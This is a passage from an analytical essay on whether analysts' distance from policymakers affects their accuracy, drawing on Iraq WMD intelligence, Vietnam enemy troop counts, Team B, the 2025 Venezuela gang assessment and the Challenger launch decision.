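The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research rejected the nuclear judgment. It called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious" and agreed with Department of Energy analysts that the aluminum tubes were for rockets. As Jervis (2010) points out in *Why Intelligence Fails*, the bureau held that the evidence did not establish that Iraq was rebuilding a nuclear program, not that Iraq had none. Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the failure for the government, adds that neither the agencies nor outside opponents of the war proposed anything close to the truth.

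The State Department's intelligence bureau, which already had a reputation for skepticism from the Vietnam War, worked for the secretary of state, who helped make policy on Iraq. The CIA belonged to no policy department. If closeness to policymakers were enough to corrupt analysis, the bureau's analysts should have been among the first to give way. Air Force intelligence, part of the Defense Department, also dissented from the judgment about the drones.

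Jervis mentions two possible replies. Powell had enough standing to shield his analysts even while he rejected their arguments, and the CIA may have attracted most of the pressure because much of the country equated it with American intelligence. A third possibility is that Powell's analysts had less reason than others to think their doubts were unwelcome, because he was a reluctant supporter of the war. If so, what their particular superior wanted to hear, as in Prendergast's model of yes men, mattered more than the distance between analysts and policymakers.

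The Department of Energy held to its technical judgment about the tubes but still accepted that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. A former analyst there said that this position "made sense politically but not substantively", according to the commission's report, as quoted in Slate's *The Big Idea*. Another said the department did not want to announce before the war that Iraq *wasn't* rebuilding. The department may have stayed firm on the engineering question and given way on the broader conclusion, much as the forensic experts' bias showed most on the more subjective instrument.

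Wilensky's doubts about dissenting footnotes apply to the Iraq estimate, because later documents often left out the dissents it contained. The CIA omitted the State Department's doubts about uranium from some later reports, including its analysis of the weapons declaration that Iraq made in December 2002. Administration officials cited the tubes in public and played down the disagreement about them.

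### Al-Qaida and the question that kept coming back

Senior officials wanted to show that Saddam was working with al-Qaida, and they asked about it constantly. Analysts responded with what they called a "purposely aggressive approach" and searched exhaustively and repeatedly for links. They found contacts but continued to say there was no operational or collaborative relationship.

The Pentagon then set up its own unit, the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group, under Undersecretary of Defense Douglas Feith. *Pillar of Truth* (Cirincione, 2006) quotes a former senior analyst who described it as "dedicated to finding every possible link between Saddam and al Qaeda". In its briefings, the unit accused the intelligence agencies of faulty analysis for failing to see an alliance between the two. The Pentagon's inspector general later judged the unit's intelligence activities inappropriate,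 according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report on "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007).

The unit studied the same subject as the agencies in the same period, but it worked for an official with a stake in the answer, had orders to look for evidence on only one side, and reached the wrong conclusion. It probably also had different staff with different prior beliefs, so this rough comparison can't show how much its orders contributed to the error.

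After the war, the Senate committee found no information that Iraq had considered using al-Qaida, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2006). The agencies' central judgment was right, though their record had flaws. Powell's speech included uncertain reports that Iraq had trained al-Qaida members, possibly in the use of chemical and biological weapons.

The judgment that Iraq and al-Qaida were not allied also rested partly on an assumption. Senator Ron Wyden's office explains in *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report* (2004) that al-Qaida's religious extremists threatened secular Arab dictators, so the two sides looked like natural enemies. But analysts also kept the usual burden of proof and wanted evidence of an alliance before they would report one, whereas they presumed that Iraq had weapons unless shown otherwise.

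### Forecasts that nobody in power had asked for

As the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, Paul Pillar was in charge of joint assessments of the region's politics, economics and society. During 2002 he saw that the administration was determined to go to war, and he started two assessments of what would come next. The State Department's policy planning staff agreed to appear as the official customer, he recalls in The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right*. So one of the assessments, the National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003), opens by saying that the director of policy planning had requested it, although Pillar had initiated it.

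The analysts expected building a democracy to be "a long, difficult, and probably turbulent process". They saw a significant chance of violence between domestic groups unless an occupying force prevented it. Sunni Arabs stood to lose their privileged position, the Shia majority would want power to match its numbers, and Saddam's victims would seek revenge. The analysts also warned that an indefinite foreign occupation would be widely unacceptable to Iraqis.

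The Senate committee published both assessments in 2007 with a report on the agencies' postwar forecasts. The Senate Democrats' *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007) shows analysts had also expected that al-Qaida would attack American personnel in Iraq and that neighboring countries would compete for influence there. The analysts thought former members of the regime might wage guerrilla warfare, alone or with terrorist groups.

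Other forecasts did badly:

- **Oil.** If the war left the oil facilities fairly intact, analysts thought Iraq could raise production from 2.4 to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months. Output stayed well below that level for years.
- **Basic services.** They noted that Iraqis had restored their infrastructure quickly after earlier wars, and tied the difficulty of doing so again mainly to damage from fighting in cities. Electricity remained scarce for years, largely because of looting, sabotage and neglect.
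- **Political Islam.** They counted its weakness in Iraq among the main advantages for democracy, though they warned that a slow recovery and a long occupation could change this. Shia religious parties won the most seats in both of the elections held in 2005.
- **Insurgency.** Armed resistance to the occupation became the main military problem. The notes to Feith's memoir, in War and Decision's *Discord in Washington*, say that the assessment flagged violent resistance but did not emphasize it as a key finding.

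The Los Angeles Times article *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges* reports that President George W. Bush, asked about the warnings in 2007, said that some of the things had happened and some had not. This is a fair point about any long list of dangers. The assessment often used "could" and "would be likely", and it made many forecasts depend on how the war went, so it was much harder to prove wrong than a statement that Iraq had a certain weapon. Some of the contrast between the two bodies of work comes from this difference in wording.

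The committee's report did not formally rate the forecasts' accuracy. Senator Dianne Feinstein thought it should have called their quality "generally high", according to The Nation's *Dems Wimp Out on Bush & Prewar Intelligence*. Her judgment seems right for the main political forecasts, which mattered most and contradicted the administration's hopes. Kerr and colleagues found that these forecasts had little or no effect on policy.

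### How far these were the same people

Most of the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons were not the ones who assessed the other questions, though they worked for the same agencies under the same most senior managers. Iraq is therefore not a natural experiment in which the same people, using the same methods, got different results because they faced different audiences.

Technical specialists, many of them in single-issue centers, did the weapons analysis. Over the previous decade, such centers and crisis task forces had drawn staff away from the regional offices, and the remaining regional experts did not review the technical work. People who had studied Iraq and its neighbors for years made the political and social forecasts. According to Kerr and colleagues, the two bodies of work "remained largely distinct and separate", with little attempt to explain what either meant for the other.

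The methods also differed. Technical analysts tended to infer a coherent program from scattered evidence and then treat the program as a capability. Regional analysts had little hard information and reasoned from Iraqi history. Three outside experts on the Middle East reviewed the draft of *Principal Challenges*, whereas estimates like the one on weapons drew on little outside opinion.

Some of the same people probably worked on both the weapons and the postwar assessments. Pillar wrote in 2006 that he had been in charge of coordinating all the agencies' assessments of Iraq, although in 2007 he described his duties as political, economic and social. Whatever his exact role, the weapons and postwar political assessments differed in their specialists, evidence, method, requester and audience, so comparing them can't show which of these differences made one more accurate than the other.

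*Principal Challenges* repeats the false belief about weapons. It lists accounting for all of Iraq's banned weapons as an immediate task for a new government, and its worst case includes Saddam using chemical or biological weapons against his own people. The analysts who understood Iraqi society so well had accepted their colleagues' conclusion as fact, an example of uncertainty absorption. Giving the weapons question to the regional experts might therefore not have produced a better answer.

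It might have helped if regional experts and technical analysts had worked together. Saddam obstructed inspectors even though this made an invasion almost certain, which was strange whether or not he had anything to hide. Jervis thinks analysts could not have been expected to solve this puzzle, but that noticing it might have led them to useful doubts. A regional expert reading the technical evidence would have been well placed to notice it. Nobody tried this before the war, so we can only guess whether it would have helped.

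### The dispute over pressure

The Senate committee's unanimous report of July 2004 found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion the following year, noting that analysts universally denied having changed a judgment for political reasons. Both inquiries attributed the failure mainly to thin evidence and poor analysis.

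Three Democratic senators on the committee defined pressure more broadly. They argued that officials had pressured analysts by announcing what Iraq possessed before the estimate was ready and by repeatedly sending them back to revise their work. Vice President Dick Cheney, for example, had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones.

The analysts' denials are only moderate evidence that political pressure didn't influence them. People often don't know what has influenced them, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments showed. Others may know and prefer not to say. When a Senate interviewer told Richard Kerr that the committee couldn't find anyone who had felt pushed, he replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." Jervis heard hints in his own confidential interviews that some people had been moved to other work, but nobody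 blamed a mistake on political pressure.

Pillar puts more weight on the political climate. He writes that everyone could see the administration was going to war and that it welcomed analysis supporting that decision but not analysis against it. In his account, officials used intelligence to justify a choice they had already made for other reasons. He says no administration policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. But he accepts that the Clinton administration and most Western intelligence services had the same view of Iraq's weapons, so pressure from the Bush administration can't have created it. Pillar had supervised the successful forecasts, which gave him an interest in how people remembered the episode.

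The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, found it hard to believe that analysts had felt no pressure to make more threatening judgments. It pointed to how quickly the agencies produced the weapons estimate, the unusual number of dissents and the Pentagon's separate intelligence operation. Its strongest evidence was a change in the agencies' nuclear judgment. Before 2002, they had apparently overestimated Iraq's chemical and biological weapons but had a generally accurate picture of the nuclear program. In the October estimate, they said the program was starting up again. If politics changed any of the agencies' answers, it was most likely the nuclear one.

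Jervis replies that new reports account for much of the change. The mistaken analysis of the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was significant pressure, and the stories about mobile laboratories started arriving in 2000. He gives most weight to assumptions that seemed so obvious that nobody defended or tested them. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war held the same belief about Iraq's weapons. Their agreement is weaker support for his explanation because allied services exchange reports, and some of the false information reached the Americans that way, but it still shows that an agency could make the mistake without a government that wanted that conclusion.

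In Jervis's view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have changed their conclusion. He writes that the evidence was good enough to convict Saddam in a civil case but not in a criminal one. An analyst who gave a 75% probability that Iraq had active programs would have received a Brier score of 0.56, compared with 0.90 for one who said 95%. Both scores are poor, but the 75% estimate would have given readers some reason to keep checking.

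Jervis also finds the best evidence of politicization in the period when checking stopped. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no banned weapons. They found nothing at a supposed biological weapons site and saw the aluminum tubes being used in rockets. The agencies did not reassess their conclusions. Some analysts may have thought the inspectors were looking in the wrong places, and it is unclear how much detail the CIA received. But Jervis suspects that people stopped examining the evidence closely once they realized the decision to go to war had been made. When one officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, a superior answered that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

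Kerr and colleagues left open whether the political climate had contributed to the agencies' uneven performance. They thought analysts might have been more willing to examine their assumptions without that climate, but that doing so would probably not have changed their long-held beliefs.

### Which explanations survive

Direct pressure from officials does not work as a general explanation for the analysts' errors. Officials pushed hardest on whether Iraq had ties to al-Qaida, and there the analysts resisted and were right. Officials had little need to push on weapons, because the analysts already agreed with them.

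Officials' agreement with the agencies about weapons may itself have done damage. Officials who disliked the answer on al-Qaida kept sending analysts back to the evidence, whereas those who liked the answer on weapons had no reason to. Jervis notes that the agencies' judgments were more accurate when they went against policy than when they supported it, though he allows that this may be a coincidence. Analysts' knowledge of what officials preferred could produce this pattern without any orders, and the analysts could honestly deny feeling pressure. The laboratory work on accountability to a known audience makes this plausible. But officials mostly ignored the forecasts about postwar Iraq, which were still largely right, so hostile questioning can't be necessary for accuracy.

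The well-known three-week deadline explains less of the error than people often assume. The rush may well have led to uneven standards and overconfident wording, but the belief in hidden weapons was already years old, and the drafters got the missiles right under the same deadline.

A shortage of secret information can't explain the difference alone either, since the regional analysts also had little of it. But the past was a good guide to their subject. Iraq's religious and ethnic divisions had developed over generations and were visible to any scholar. The weapons question depended on decisions that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about, in a country that had successfully hidden weapons before and still behaved as if it were hiding them. Reasoning from history worked for Iraqi society, where the divisions had persisted, but failed for the weapons because Saddam's policy had changed.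 This explanation doesn't require the analysts to have differed in honesty or skill, and it also accounts for why countries with other governments and reporting lines made the same error.

The way the agencies were organized better explains what happened after the error than the error itself. Regional experts did not review a technical center's work, a final text differed from most analysts' view of the drones, and later reports omitted the State Department's dissent. Warnings about Curveball did not reach the secretary of state. On March 7, 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The American agencies had not revised their estimate when the invasion began about two weeks later.

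## Vietnam, Team B and Venezuela: whether distance from policymakers improves accuracy

The State Department's dissent on Iraq showed that closeness to policymakers does not always spoil a judgment. In three other American disputes, the people making the assessment worked at different distances from those with a stake in it. In Vietnam, a military command estimated the strength of the enemy it was fighting while civilians in Washington checked its figures. In 1976, a panel of outsiders reassessed the Soviet threat. In 2025, the White House put a question about Venezuela to a council of senior analysts, whose leaders soon lost their jobs.

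### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967, American forces in South Vietnam were fighting the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the regular army of North Vietnam. The American command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, kept the official count of enemy forces, known as the order of battle. In May the count was 292,000, but the CIA thought the true figure was probably around 500,000.

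Harold Ford, a former CIA officer, tells the story in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), an official CIA history. The CIA and the command largely agreed on the number of full-time enemy soldiers but disagreed about the irregulars, who included guerrillas, village self-defense forces, secret self-defense forces and groups called assault youth. The command listed 112,760 irregulars, a number that had not changed for a year and a half. George Allen, a veteran CIA analyst, said that the command had done almost no real research on these forces and still relied on a rough guess his own team had made in 1962. In January 1967, the CIA's estimators put the irregulars at 250,000 to 300,000.

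Part of the dispute was about definitions. The command's officers argued that part-time village fighters were hard to count and had little military value. An army could reasonably leave them out of a count of combat troops, but it couldn't then present the lower total as evidence that the enemy was shrinking.

The enemy total mattered because the command was predicting a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them, and a sudden upward correction would have made that prediction less convincing. In August 1967, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned that counting the self-defense forces would raise the total from about 299,000 to at least 420,000. He wrote that the command had projected "an image of success" for months and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher number.

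Some of the command's specialists agreed with the CIA. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran its order-of-battle section, told Allen privately that he shared the estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. According to Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure, admitted years later that he had not believed it. The command had the knowledge to correct the number, but its senior officers would not accept the correction.

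Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, wanted one agreed figure for a national estimate. In September he sent his special assistant for Vietnam, George Carver, to Saigon with a team of analysts. Carver cabled back that the command's officers were stonewalling, "obviously under orders" to keep the total below 300,000. After three days of angry argument, he largely accepted their position. The two sides agreed on 249,000 for the enemy's forces and a separate 85,000 for its political organizers, and gave no number for the self-defense forces and similar groups.

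The agencies' final estimate, issued in November, gave an even lower figure. Its conclusions listed 118,000 regulars and 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas, or 208,000 at most, compared with 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. The drafters explained deep in the text that the categories had changed. This was a damaging case of uncertainty absorption, because someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the enemy had lost almost a third of its strength.

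Witnesses disagree about whether Helms ordered Carver to give way. Helms later said he did not remember doing so, but that Carver already knew that Helms wanted agreed figures and did not care what they were. Helms was already arguing with the military and the White House over whether bombing North Vietnam was working, and he may not have wanted a second dispute. The CIA did not answer to the command, but its director needed the military's cooperation on other questions.

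### What the Tet offensive settled

On January 30, 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacks across South Vietnam that reached 39 of its 44 provincial capitals within two days. The attacks discredited the idea that the enemy was too weak for a major offensive. Irregulars took part in large numbers, so the claim that they had no military value looked wrong too.

The command's account of the battle was also inconsistent. It estimated that 77,000 enemy troops had attacked and that 38,600 had died. A CIA officer pointed out that, at the usual rate of 1.5 wounded for every man killed, casualties would have totaled 96,500, more than the whole attacking force. The command must have undercounted the attackers, exaggerated the deaths, or both.

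The Tet Offensive did not reveal the size of the enemy's forces, because an army of 300,000 could have mounted the same attack as easily as one of 500,000. Carver continued to defend the Saigon agreement, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up showed that its figures were about right. In May 1968 the military was still estimating 280,000 to 330,000 and the CIA 450,000 to 600,000, and they never resolved the difference. The best evidence that the command's total was too low is what its own intelligence officers later admitted.

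The CIA made its own mistake about Tet. In November and December 1967, a small group of analysts at its Saigon station, led by Bob Layton, sent Washington three warnings that the enemy was preparing an all-out offensive, including attacks on cities. Analysts at headquarters instead expected the enemy to continue a long war of attrition, because that seemed to them the rational course. Carver passed one of Layton's papers to the White House with a note saying that it "should not be read as the considered opinion of this Agency".

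Officers at the Saigon station had tended to defend the command's ceiling on troop numbers because they worried that a higher one would be politically embarrassing. The station therefore leaned toward the wrong answer on numbers but was right about the offensive, while the reverse was true of headquarters. The officers who defended the ceiling may not have been the ones who were right about the offensive, since Layton had arrived from Washington only in mid-1967. His group relied heavily on captured documents and prisoner interrogations, but headquarters had seen the documents too and read them differently.

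On another question about the same war, the military was right and the CIA was wrong. From 1965 to 1970 they disagreed about how many weapons were reaching communist forces through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Mobley (2024), in *Cambodia's Role in Shipping Arms to Communist Forces in South Vietnam, 1966–70*, concludes that military intelligence in Vietnam consistently gave higher and more accurate figures. The CIA's economists changed their minds only in mid-1970, when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler supplied proof.

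Thin evidence explains part of the CIA's error. According to an internal history cited in *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019), another cause was that some analysts thought the military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. These analysts were free of the command's interests but had political preferences of their own. The military had favored a low estimate of enemy troops and a high estimate of enemy supplies, both of which suited its case, but only its preference on supplies happened to match the facts.

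### The State Department reviews itself

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research emerged from the Vietnam War with the best reputation of any American agency that analyzed it. In late 1968 its director, Thomas Hughes, commissioned a review of the bureau's judgments on Vietnam over the previous eight years. The department kept most of the 596-page review secret until 2003. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, reportedly read it in 1969 and found the bureau's work even more accurate than the CIA's, according to the National Security Archive's *Intelligence and Vietnam* (2004).

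Hughes did not supervise or edit the review, but the reviewers were hardly independent, because they were assessing their own judgments and those of their friends. Howells, Avery and Greene acknowledge in *Introductory Note* that all three had worked on Vietnam in the bureau during most of the crucial periods.

Hughes's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* describes the bureau as "tenaciously pessimistic" from 1963 onward. It doubted that South Vietnam's governments would last, that bombing would work, and that the military was counting all the enemy's forces. Most of these doubts proved correct, but someone who always expects the worst will often be right in a war that goes badly. A better test would be whether the bureau could tell which programs would fail and which would succeed, and uniform pessimism can't show that. The bureau also warned that China would intervene if the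 United States went too far in attacking the North. That forecast is hard to score because it depended on a threshold that American forces may never have crossed.

The bureau's clearest error concerned the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, when the Johnson administration reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American ships. The second attack never happened. Prados points out in *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* that the bureau's papers at the time treated it as real, as did the review's critique nearly five years later. Hughes replies that officials in the bureau and elsewhere quickly passed on doubts by word of mouth. That may be true, but the doubts were missing from the written record that the review was supposed to assess.

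Hughes gives several reasons for the bureau's independence. It had only about 350 people, with no more than a dozen working on Vietnam, and its leaders agreed with its analysts. The director signed the main papers and briefed senior officials on them in person. The Pentagon could also safely ignore such a small office, though in 1963 the bureau's criticism of Pentagon statistics annoyed it enough that it recommended a reprimand.

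None of these reasons involves distance from policy. In 1962 the bureau's director, Roger Hilsman, and its main analyst on South Vietnam wrote President Kennedy a plan to resettle villagers away from the insurgents. The bureau also joined the Saigon agreement of September 1967, despite its doubts about the military's numbers.

### Outsiders chosen for their views

By the mid-1970s, conservative critics had a serious complaint about American estimates of Soviet forces. Analysts had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy in the 1960s, and Warner records that President Nixon complained about this to intelligence officers in 1969. The president's board of outside intelligence advisers pressed for a second opinion. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let outside panels study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts.

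Two of the panels examined technical questions about air defense and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B. Its members acknowledged in their report that the organizers had picked them because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. One member was Daniel Graham, a retired general who had defended the low troop count in Saigon.

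| Team B's judgment | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | It had about 235 |
| It might already have a working system for detecting submarines without sound, since the lack of one was hard to explain | No sign of such a system emerged |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to hold back its strategic forces | In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed markedly from 1976 |
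| Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, not to maintain a stable balance | Mixed: the military planned to fight one, but former Soviet officials said after the Cold War that the leadership feared it and was deterred |

In the submarine argument, as in the later reasoning about Iraq, missing evidence was taken as a sign of something hidden. Team B's members did not work for the CIA, and nobody at the agency could block their conclusions or their promotions. But whoever picks a panel's members can largely determine its conclusions, and the Senate Intelligence Committee reached much the same verdict in 1978. Something similar happens when an AI developer hires a third-party evaluator known for relaxed views, or a campaign group hires one known for alarmed views.

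Pipes defended the one-sidedness as the purpose of the exercise. The government's analysts had already made the milder case, and Team B's job was to find out how strong the opposing case could be. He also argued that the CIA wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The criticism was fair, since Soviet military doctrine took fighting such a war seriously. Adversarial panels can be useful if readers treat their reports as arguments for one side. A second panel arguing the optimistic case from the same evidence would have helped readers remember to do so.

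The government's own analysts were not especially accurate either. A 1989 CIA review found that national estimates since the mid-1970s had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) attributes the harder line in that decade's estimates to sustained political pressure. The analysts may also have been overcorrecting for the missiles they had missed in the 1960s, much as their successors did on Iraq.

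### The Venezuelan gang

In January 2025, the new Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan criminal gang, to invade the United States. The council writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. Curlee, who passed on the request as a White House official, says the question came from Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Its wording nearly matched the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows a president to detain and deport citizens of an invading country. In March, President Trump invoked the act against alleged members of the gang.

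The council's April 2025 assessment contradicted the legal case. It found that President Nicolás Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States, although lax conditions in Venezuela helped the gang operate. FBI analysts partly agreed, but thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped members migrate.

Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the conclusion, according to Curlee. The chair refused. In May, Gabbard removed him and another senior analyst. *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* (Tompkins, 2025) quotes both sides without endorsing either. Gabbard's office said it had to act "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Former intelligence leaders said the council was punished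 for refusing "a nakedly political request".

A superior can properly ask analysts to think again, for example after spotting a weak argument or new evidence. But neither Tompkins nor Curlee reports that officials gave such a reason. Curlee is a strong critic of the administration, so her account needs some caution, but nobody disputes that the removals followed an unwelcome finding, and that sequence is good evidence of pressure.

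The analysts' standing firm isn't evidence that their finding was correct, and the FBI's partial disagreement shows that the facts left some room for doubt. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and captured records or testimony may eventually show whether the finding was right. The question was also narrow. Even if Maduro's government never directed the gang, it might have tolerated the gang or taken its money, and a requester who wanted to understand the relationship would have asked about that too.

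The council's rules required objectivity, and an ombudsman could hear complaints about political interference. But the ombudsman works inside the director's office, and the director could dismiss the council's leaders. These safeguards may have protected the assessment's wording, but not the careers of the people responsible for it. Curlee expects the example to silence other analysts. This is plausible but will be hard to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that analysts decide not to write.

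### How close analysts should sit

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian (no relation to Joe Kent), ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967 and made the classic case for keeping analysts at a distance from policymakers. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on his career, describes how policymakers who agreed with an estimate thought it told them nothing new, while those who disagreed attacked its methods or its authors. Kent concluded that analysts could only be as disinterested as possible and hope their credibility would persuade policymakers. His office was still often wrong. In September 1962 it judged the Soviet Union unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and a month later American planes photographed them there.

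Robert Gates, a later CIA director, worried more about analysis that nobody reads because it ignores the questions policymakers face. Carver's career supports both men. He briefed the secretary of defense every week and saw the president's national security adviser almost as often, and a colleague complained that this turned him from an independent analyst into a courtier. Yet in March 1968 he gave President Johnson and his senior advisers a much bleaker picture of the war than he usually did. An official who knew the group thought the briefing had tremendous influence because Carver was usually optimistic. Days later, Johnson announced that he would seek negotiations and not run again. Ford thinks other pressures mattered more than the briefing, but the State Department's bureau had been pessimistic for years without changing the policy.

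Tompkins argues that some sensitivity to policymakers is proper, since they are entitled to decide which subjects analysts study. That is compatible with Kent's position if analysts still reach their own conclusions. Tompkins also suggests that analysts could make unwelcome findings more acceptable by listing signs to watch for instead of stating a conclusion. This might keep a report in circulation, but it relies on policymakers to draw a conclusion they don't want to reach.

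Placement best explains what happened to judgments that people had already formed. Hawkins privately believed one number but was under orders to defend another, and Carver gave up a figure he had argued for. Ford's *Why CIA Analysts Were So Doubtful About Vietnam* attributes much of the agency's candor about the war to its position in the bureaucracy. But that position didn't stop its analysts from misreading the enemy's strategy before Tet or missing the weapons in Cambodia.

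Someone who always trusted the more distant assessor would have been right about the number of enemy troops, but wrong to prefer CIA headquarters to its Saigon station about the offensive, the CIA to the military about the Cambodian port, and Team B to the government's analysts about the Backfire bomber. Four well-known disputes are not a fair sample, so they can't show that distance makes judgments worse. But they give little reason to expect that moving an evaluation team further from the people it serves will, by itself, make the team more accurate.

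## Spacecraft, aircraft, drugs and pesticides: how reporting lines and questions shaped safety findings

Safety assessors sometimes learn within hours whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never do. An official inquiry may then question everyone involved in the safety assessment. Inquiries and court cases have left unusually full records of disputes over a spacecraft, an airliner, a painkiller and a weedkiller. The spacecraft dispute depended on who had to prove the case, the airliner dispute on whom the assessors worked for, the painkiller dispute on which office could act, and the weedkiller dispute partly on which question the assessors set out to answer.

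### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings should have held it in. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch.

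On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F. On the coldest previous launch, the seals had been at 53°F and soot had blown past them. The engineers described their concerns on a conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought they wanted a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle program. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they were only raising questions and did not tell Aldrich.

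A larger call began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, argued that cold would harden the rings and slow them as they moved to close the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. Someone objected that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F.

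Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked for the view of Thiokol's program manager, Joe Kilminster, who said he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy answered that the data did not change the existing case for flying. At some point that night he also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

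At about 10:30 Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's most senior executive on the call, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing three times as much material as any had lost in flight, and that a second ring would hold if the first failed.

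Kilminster rejoined the call at about 11 and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Soon afterward, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the seals. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

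### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that he had spent years defending Thiokol's readiness to Marshall, and that he realized only days later that the roles had switched that evening. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and Thiokol could not do it. Damaged seals had always held well enough before, so nobody could prove they would fail this time. But nobody could show they would work so far below the temperature of any earlier launch, either. The evidence was too thin to settle the question, so the decision would go against whichever side had to prove its case.

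The engineers had better evidence than they realized. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, notes that nobody compared temperature with damage across all earlier launches until two Commission investigators did so after the accident. All four flights with seals at 63°F or colder had damage, compared with three of the other 20. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The argument that night centered on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which did not show this pattern.

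Overlooking such a comparison is an ordinary mistake that engineers could make under any reporting line. But Thiokol would not have needed the comparison if it had only had to show that the launch might be unsafe.

NASA's engineers and managers also disagreed about the shuttle's general safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, collected their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

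Unusually for risk judgments, these estimates could be checked against later events. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and about 39% under the engineers'. NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, so the risk to the earlier flights was probably higher than the average for the whole program.

The contrast is less clear for the shuttle's main engines. Management again estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000, and Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000, about 33 times lower than Marshall's figure. An independent consultant suggested 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers might have been more confident out of loyalty to their employer or because they knew the engines better. No shuttle was ever lost to a main-engine failure,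 which is consistent with every estimate except perhaps the consultant's.

### Two readings of the same night

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upward.

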